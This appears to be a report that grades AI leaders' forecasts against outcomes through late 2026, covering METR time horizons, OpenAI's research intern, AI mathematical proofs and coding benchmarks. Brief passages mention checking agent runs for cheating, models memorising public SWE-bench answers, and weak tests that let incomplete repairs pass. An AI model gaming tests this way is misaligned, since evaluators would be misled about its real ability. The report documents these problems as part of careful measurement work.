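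Programmers adopted agents first, and researchers have studied them more carefully than other workers. The best-known experiment comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the mature software projects they worked on. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript.

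The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Because the same developers did both kinds of task, differences in skill between AI users and non-users couldn't explain the result.

With AI, the tasks took 19 percent longer (95 percent confidence interval: about 2 to 40 percent longer). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. This error matters for the rest of this section because most evidence on agents at work consists of people's own estimates.

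The trial is weaker evidence about agents at the end of 2025. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI programming changed dramatically between April and December of that year. It attributes much of the change to Claude Code and Codex, the software around the models, rather than to the models themselves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. According to the blogger Dubach, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. The intervals ran from 38 percent less time for returning developers and 15 percent less for new recruits to 9 percent more for both groups, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

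METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to join the trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect and probably understated the speed-up.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but saves no time on the rest. Across all ten, AI reduces the total time by 25 percent. If the developer keeps the five that AI helps with out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

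In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this. The speed-up was 6 percent over the whole sample but 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted, before tasks were randomly assigned, would go much faster with AI. It was 25 percent for the developer who seemed to gain most, but selecting the top developer after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, because luck partly determines who comes top.

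By late 2025, many experienced programmers wouldn't give up AI even for a paid study, which is enough to conclude that the first agents were in regular use. The measured times are weaker evidence about speed than these refusals are about use.

Agent use was much patchier outside programming. In a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 people by the consultancy McKinsey, 23 percent said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with agents. In any single department, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10 percent reported expansion. Altman's prediction covered only the "first" agents, however, so use by a minority of companies is enough to fulfil it.

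### The output of whole companies

Faster programmers don't necessarily change what a company produces, so the third test needs evidence about companies, and that evidence is weak for 2025.

The broadest survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The results are for all types of AI, so they can't isolate the effect of agents. But if agents had materially changed the output of companies in general by the end of 2025, some of that effect should have appeared.

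The companies that build AI are the most likely exception. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. METR's first trial is a reason to discount such estimates heavily. Even so, a gain a quarter that size would be a material change, and it would have come only a few months after Altman's deadline.

Agents still fall short of what most people would call joining a workforce. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI ability. This counts against the metaphor of joining the workforce more than against the claim about output, because companies can get a lot of use out of a tool that doesn't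 meet the standard for an employee.

| Test | 31 December 2025 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on sale | Passed | Passed |
| Agents in regular use | Passed, mainly among programmers | Passed |
| Measurable change in company output | Not shown | Likely at some AI developers, not shown for companies in general |

If graded as a forecast, Altman's sentence would have earned a partial, because the condition about output failed. If Anthropic's staff are right about the direction of the change, the slip ratio is at most about 1.25, because their poll came just under 15 months after a statement that allowed 12. If "companies" means companies in general, the ratio is at least 1.9 and still rising.

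### How METR measures the length of a task

Several predictions concern how long an agent can work alone. How long it runs before stopping is a poor measure of ability, because a bad agent can run for hours without making progress. In September 2025 Anthropic said that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had kept working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at about two hours.

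*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a METR measure that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The version from January 2026 has 228.
2. They pay professionals to attempt the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no reliable time exists, they use an estimate.
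3. They run the AI agent six times on each task and check the runs for cheating.
4. They fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task, then find the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve in the last step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the time. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 137 minutes, and a horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent success. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. The curve then puts GPT-5's chance on an eight-hour task at about 26 percent.

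According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that would take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 137 minutes therefore doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task of that length. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person.

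The estimates have wide error ranges, especially for the best models. With the new tasks, METR (2026) raised its estimate for GPT-5 from about 138 to 214 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent range of 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more.

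In March METR (2026) found that choosing other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

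The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days with its new tasks and 165 days with the old ones.

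### Eight-hour days and unlimited ones

In September 2025, Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that AI agents would work full eight-hour days by mid-2026. His prediction is not counted in the totals, but it is a useful comparison. He based it on METR's trend, so METR's time horizon is the right measure for judging it.

By February 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the number literally, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. On the least favourable curve, the estimate would fall from 12 hours to 7.8, just short of a working day. But in ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

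In May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, a stronger model, and a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that the estimate for Mythos was near or above 16 hours, well before the deadline. The prediction is a hit, and if Opus 4.6 met it, the slip ratio is about 0.5.

Schrittwieser didn't need inside information to get this right. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's 137 minutes, so at 165 days per doubling, METR's trend reaches it around the start of June 2026. Anyone who had extended that trend would have predicted almost the same date, and would also have been a little too cautious.

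Suleyman made a much bolder forecast in 2025, saying that AI able to act over unlimited periods would basically exist by the end of 2026. That deadline is 26 days away. No finite test can confirm "unlimited", and as of March METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The word "basically" makes the forecast even harder to judge. He can already point to products that keep running for days, if that is what he meant, but the evidence is against him if he meant agents that people can leave alone with work of any length.

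In November 2026, METR published new test results on tasks relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving here as well. METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

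Evidence from work inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 percent success and calculated that those implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The benchmark horizons were converted from Epoch's index, not measured by METR, and the internal tasks may include some that nobody could finish. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of a 33-fold difference. Unless Suleyman's forecast counts only how long an agent runs, it is on course to be wrong.

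### Job forecasts with later deadlines

METR gives three reasons why even a reliable eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do every job. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while employees know their projects well. The tasks come mainly from computing. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't grade. Forecasts about jobs therefore need separate evidence, and the two best-known forecasts aren't due yet.

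| Speaker | Date | Claim | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | May 2030 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks in office work done at a computer within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 |

Amodei's claim is about jobs, which governments count, although their figures won't show how many of the losses AI caused. Suleyman's claim is harder to check because it is about tasks, which no official statistics count. Amodei's "could" raises the same difficulty as Altman's "may".

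## Automated research and scientific discovery

One deadline for automating office work, which OpenAI set for its own research, has already passed. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI was aiming for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

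### From goal to definition

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman's words in the livestream, and The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* summarises Pachocki's part. Altman posted his own summary on X the day after the livestream, and Kellogg (2025) reproduced it in *automated research*. OpenAI defines the intern in *Research acceleration* (2026), the post in which it announced its success.

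| Date | Speaker | What OpenAI would have, or had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Altman | "An intern-level AI research assistant" | Engadget |
| 28 October 2025 | Pachocki | A system with "research intern" capabilities that would greatly speed up human research | The Decoder's summary |
| 29 October 2025 | Altman | An "automated" research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models | Kellogg |
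| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | A system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |

None of the three October versions defines an intern, so a listener could have imagined anything from a helper that repairs broken scripts to a student who runs a small project. The September definition is harder to meet than the October wording in that it adds tasks that take a few days, but easier in that it omits the number of chips and the speed-up. The phrases "well-defined" and "under human direction" also limit the system to questions someone else has chosen, as most people would expect of an intern.

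OpenAI hedged the goal heavily when setting it. Altman called the September date "plausible" and wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal". *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a LessWrong post, reports that the livestream also included a warning that the company might be "completely wrong" about its dates. A reporter at The Information nevertheless called it a "very specific prediction". By 29 September 2026 Altman was calling it a prediction too. According to Constantin, he told an audience of developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months.

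This report counts OpenAI's intern target as a company goal rather than a prediction. Calling it a prediction is easy now that OpenAI has met it, but if the company had failed, Altman could have pointed to his caveat that it "may totally fail", and critics would have had little reason to fault him.

### The evidence in September

Most of OpenAI's evidence in September was about how much its staff used agents. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

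The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours uses 3.1 agent workdays, even if all four fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked, a claim OpenAI had not made. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown a matching rise in scientific results.

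Other signs related more closely to the work an intern does. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that time. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that people had taken their questions to another team.

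OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain result. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Whether agents can do tasks of a few days

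On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer figures, this time for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents probably improved, but the figures can't show by how much. OpenAI had changed its method since September, and it warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If people learn to give agents only the tasks that agents do well, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same.

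The average also covers tasks with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Whether an intern with that record would be useful or a burden would depend on the team.

None of these figures covers a task of a few days, because the longest group ends at eight hours, or one working day. At the developer conference in September, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said that its models completed more than a third of "day-long" research tasks without help. That fits the figure for four to eight hours but does not cover longer tasks either.

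The logistic curve that METR uses for its time horizons gives a rough idea of what happens beyond that. Suppose the typical task in the two groups takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range. Success rates of 46 and 35 percent then imply a 50 percent horizon (h) of about 2.2 hours and a slope (k) of about 0.66. For a task of three working days, or 24 hours, the curve gives

1 ÷ (1 + (24 ÷ 2.2)^0.66) ≈ 17 percent.

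The same calculation with the March figures gives about 3 percent. The true numbers could be quite different, because 24 hours is far outside the range of the data and two points aren't enough to test the shape of the curve. For shorter tasks, the curve agrees fairly well with Naam's comparison of OpenAI's data with benchmarks. The curve puts 80 percent success at tasks of about 16 minutes, and Naam's comparison implies about 12. Both rely on OpenAI's internal figures, so their agreement helps check the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the data are accurate.

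If agents can finish about one in six three-day tasks alone, OpenAI can truthfully say that its system "can" do such tasks. The definition also allows human direction, which would raise the success rate. But most people would expect an intern who "can" do a job to succeed more than one time in six. The published figures make OpenAI's claim about tasks of a few days believable but don't demonstrate it.

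METR's tests don't settle the matter either. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR used different scoring rules to produce three estimates of the model's time horizon, one of them more than 270 hours, and considered none of them robust.

### Who graded the intern

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Nobody outside the company could check the work. The objection is strongest on the definition, because OpenAI wrote it after learning what its agents could do.

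OpenAI could choose the definition late, but it couldn't change the date, which had been public for ten months. It also published evidence that weakened its case, which suggests that it wanted more than a headline. It reported the human interventions, admitted that the usage figures were hard to interpret, and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as those figures had. In November, OpenAI said humans were "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

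The researchers' own choices are further evidence. By October the median researcher's daily use of AI had risen to $2,400, though part of the rise may come from more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That answer is hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Interviewees also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

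A better test, proposed by Gear Live, is whether improved models arrive faster than before. No outside group has assessed OpenAI this way, but METR published a similar assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Although the result is about another company, it makes OpenAI's account of its own progress easier to believe.

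Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work of developing new models in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

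Anthropic's 26 percent is lower than OpenAI's 46 percent partly because OpenAI measures how much of the work given to agents they complete, while Anthropic tries to measure how much of all the team's work they do. If a team has 100 hours of work and gives agents 50 hours' worth, of which they complete half, the result is 50 percent by OpenAI's method and 25 percent by Anthropic's. The two companies may therefore be at a similar stage.

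This report grades the intern goal as a hit. Altman promised an intern-level assistant when he spoke, and by September OpenAI had agents that took well-defined tasks from researchers and often finished them, though they often needed help. The original goal did not require tasks lasting a few days, which OpenAI added only when it announced success. Altman mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs in his summary the day after he spoke. Anyone who counts that number as part of the promise would have to wait for OpenAI to show that it met the condition before grading the goal a hit.

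The announcement came 313 days after the livestream. A deadline of 30 September allowed 337 days, so the slip ratio is 0.93. If "by September" meant the first of the month, the ratio is 1.02. A stricter goal, an intern that reliably finishes three-day tasks alone, has not been met, so its ratio is at least 1.2.

### The full researcher, due in March 2028

OpenAI has until 31 March 2028 to meet its second goal, but the wording has already changed. The Decoder described Pachocki's plan as a "fully autonomous" researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026 OpenAI instead described an automated researcher that could "work under human supervision". Kahn understood this to mean a system that sets its own research questions and needs less supervision than the intern. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap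 revealed*, and an earlier definition would make the eventual assessment more meaningful.

Choosing what to study will probably be the hardest part. When OpenAI sorted its agents' work by type, it found that high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what they wrote. In the November interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If these impressions from interviews are right, the agents began contributing ideas about a year and a half before the deadline.

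### Forecasts of discoveries

OpenAI's leaders also made forecasts about AI in science generally. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This counts as a forecast because he wrote "likely", and its deadline is 31 December 2026.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems capable of "more significant discoveries" would exist in 2028 and beyond, though it added that it could be wrong. OpenAI counted both discoveries that AI makes alone and those it helps people make.

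The forecast for 2026 required little foresight, because AI had arguably made very small discoveries already. At about the time of the forecast, OpenAI published case studies of GPT-5 in science and presented some of them as new results obtained with AI. The company had picked the examples, and it warned that the model could invent citations and produce convincing but false proofs. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, by then head of OpenAI's science programme, wrote in the company's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) that "we're still early".

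Progress in mathematics was then much faster than the company had expected. Patwardhan said OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 decades-old open problems by late September. On 6 October the company released a collection of results from an internal model, many with versions that a computer could check. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Larger results followed within weeks.

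On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company published the proof on 26 October, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture. You can turn a needle to point in every direction inside a region with almost no area. The conjecture is that such a region can never be so thin that it loses a dimension, as a ball would if flattened into a disc. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

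On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about the limits of calculation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, covered both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the grid has a and b in its top row and c and d below, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. In a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of its size. Lance Fortnow, another specialist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result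 of the year".

**Planning with limited resources.** A day later OpenAI released a new method for linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources. A factory might use linear programming to decide how much of each product to make with the steel and labour it has. The number of steps the new method takes depends only on how many products and limits there are, while the older efficient methods could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. Sophie Huiberts, who works on such methods, described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as the answer to one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI's models solved the other the same day.

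In November, AI also helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Altman's forecast is a hit, because new proofs of old conjectures are novel insights on any reasonable reading. If we date the hit to the collection of 6 October, the latest sensible choice, the slip ratio is 0.85. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 is also a hit if we read "very small" as a minimum. Both forecasts count as early hits because their deadlines are still 26 days away.

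The forecast for 2028 also came true early, and it was too cautious. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came out less than a year after OpenAI's post and 14 months before 2028 began. The slip ratio is about 0.45 measured to the start of 2028 and about 0.3 measured to the end of that year.

Proofs in mathematics seem enough to meet OpenAI's forecast, which named no field, and it would be odd to deny that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a significant discovery. One could object that OpenAI meant science as a whole, because the same post looked forward to faster progress in materials, drug development and climate modelling. On that reading the forecast would still be open, since proofs in mathematics don't show that AI can make comparable discoveries in a laboratory.

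### Errors in both directions

OpenAI expected significant discoveries more than a year later than they came, although it had better information than almost anyone about its next models. Its forecast is a counterexample to the common suspicion that AI leaders err only by promising too much too soon, since they profit from excitement. Amodei's forecast about code does fit that suspicion.

Differences between kinds of work may explain the two errors better than the speakers' optimism does. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can try many approaches and learn which ones work. Much of the work in a company can't be checked this way, so people have to review it. METR's November tests, as Newsroom America described them, showed a similar divide. An insider who expects AI to improve at about the same rate everywhere will expect progress too soon in office work and too late in mathematics.

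This is only one cautious forecast, however, and caution can also serve a company's interests. In the post where it predicted very small discoveries, OpenAI argued that AI at around its current level should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". Modest expectations for the following year made that argument easier to accept. The post was also an official statement, which the company presumably wrote more carefully than an executive speaks in an interview.

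The error still matters to anyone who corrects for hype by lengthening every predicted timeline. Tripling Amodei's six months would have given a good estimate of when AI would write 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code, but tripling OpenAI's timeline would have put the first significant discoveries in 2032.

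## Benchmarks, exams and programming contests

Predictions about benchmarks should be even easier to grade than forecasts of mathematical discoveries. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models, and companies usually publish a new model's scores on the day they announce it. Someone who predicts that a model will score 90 percent on a named test within a year has specified the task, the threshold and the deadline.

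AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. The only hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It isn't counted in this report's totals because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made it, is a researcher and not an AI executive. He put the chance at 16 percent or more in a bet with another researcher, Paul Christiano, who put it at 8 percent. Calling a 16 percent forecast a hit is generous, but Yudkowsky beat Christiano by at least one bit under the logarithmic score.

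A published score can still mislead. A model with an even chance of solving each problem gets about half right in one attempt, but about 94 percent if it has four independent attempts and only the best counts. Letting several copies of a model work together also raises the score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). The highest score may also belong to a model that the public can't use. If some of the questions are faulty, even a perfect programmer can't reach 100 percent.

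### Amodei's forecast for SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair. It gets credit only if the repair passes every hidden test, which together check that the issue is fixed and nothing else has broken. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had screened for fairness.

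In an interview published on 11 November 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said the best score had gone from 3 to 50 percent in ten months, and "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%". He added that he didn't know, and that it "might even be less than that", most likely meaning less than a year. The word "probably" makes this a forecast, with a deadline of 11 November 2025.

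The forecast of 90 percent was wrong. Even at the end of December, the best score was 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI. The failure rate had fallen from half of the problems to about a fifth. Outside forecasters surveyed around the start of 2025 were also too optimistic, with a median guess of 88 percent for the end of the year.

Amodei had allowed for some slowing, since a gain of 47 points in ten months would, at that rate, have taken the score past 100 percent within a year. Verified didn't exist at the beginning of 2024, so his 3 percent presumably came from the original SWE-bench, which contained many unfair problems. Some of the rise to 50 percent would then have come from changing the test. Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's o3 model reached 71.7 percent within weeks of the interview, and the next nine points took a year.

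### Whether 90 percent was possible

The faulty questions partly excuse Amodei. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

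If no fair solution could pass any of those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the forecast was impossible. Epoch AI estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the questions were faulty, which would allow a score of 90 to 95 percent, and found that at least one of the models it had run had solved 87 percent of the problems. Even by Epoch AI's estimate, Amodei was predicting a nearly perfect result.

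In April 2026, Anthropic passed 90 percent with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9 percent averaged over five trials, according to its system card. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had doubted that such a score was achievable.

One explanation is that the model had memorized some answers. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's own model, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not, along with a correct guess about which later version of the software had introduced it.

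To check for memorization, Anthropic had another Claude model compare each answer with the original repair and estimate the chance that Mythos had memorized it. Anthropic then filtered out the problems with the most suspect answers. At the main setting, this removed between 8 and 15 percent of the problems in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization didn't explain the improvement, though it acknowledged that Mythos might have memorized some of the harder problems. The results are good evidence that Mythos was much better than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that its 93.9 percent score accurately measured its ability.

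Amodei predicted a score, though, and Mythos reached it. The slip ratio is 1.4, measured to the model's announcement on 7 April 2026, about five months late. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic restricted access to that model. The public version of its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.0 percent in June, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The forecast didn't require a public model, so 1.4 is the fairer figure.

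Future predictions about coding benchmarks will face the same trouble. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks were broken. By then, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Scores can rise above 70 percent despite the broken tasks because some of Pro's tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass.

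### The world's best competitive programmer

In programming contests, people write short programs to solve difficult puzzles against the clock. The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025) describes an event on 3 February 2025 at which Altman and Weil spoke to students in Tokyo. Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later one in the top 10,000 and o3 175th. He said an internal model was already at about 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

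Altman's remark goes into the totals as ungradable because of the "maybe". Weil was bolder on a podcast in March. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025) quotes him as saying he thought "this is the year" that AI became better than humans by the competitive coding benchmark. That would count as a forecast, but the totals exclude it because there is no transcript to check the press quotation against. The quotation also doesn't specify whether AI had to beat most competitors, which o3 already did, or all of them.

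The two remarks are still worth testing, because three reasonable yardsticks give three different answers.

| Yardstick | Human competitors | Result in 2025 | Was AI the best by December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | Anyone who enters its online contests | No published rating for OpenAI's best model at year's end | No verdict |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July | 12 of the world's top individuals | OpenAI second | No |
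| ICPC final, September | Teams of university students | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems, best human team 11 | Yes |

**Codeforces** is a website that runs regular programming contests and rates competitors much as chess players are rated. Altman was almost certainly using its rankings, since 42neurons' *OpenAI models' Codeforces elo ratings over time* gives the same 175th place for o3. Codeforces is therefore the fairest test of his remark and Weil's, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rating for the models it had in December 2025. Even the 50th place was an internal OpenAI estimate.

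AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds an annual final with two divisions. In the heuristic division, programmers spend hours improving an approximate solution to a problem that is impractical to solve exactly. In the algorithmic division, they must find exact and efficient solutions. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, narrowly won the heuristic final in July 2025. OpenAI's model came second after leading for most of the ten hours. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithmic division.

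Two months later OpenAI did better at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for universities, where its system solved all 12 problems. The system had the same five hours as the students and sent its answers to the official judge, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Google's system solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

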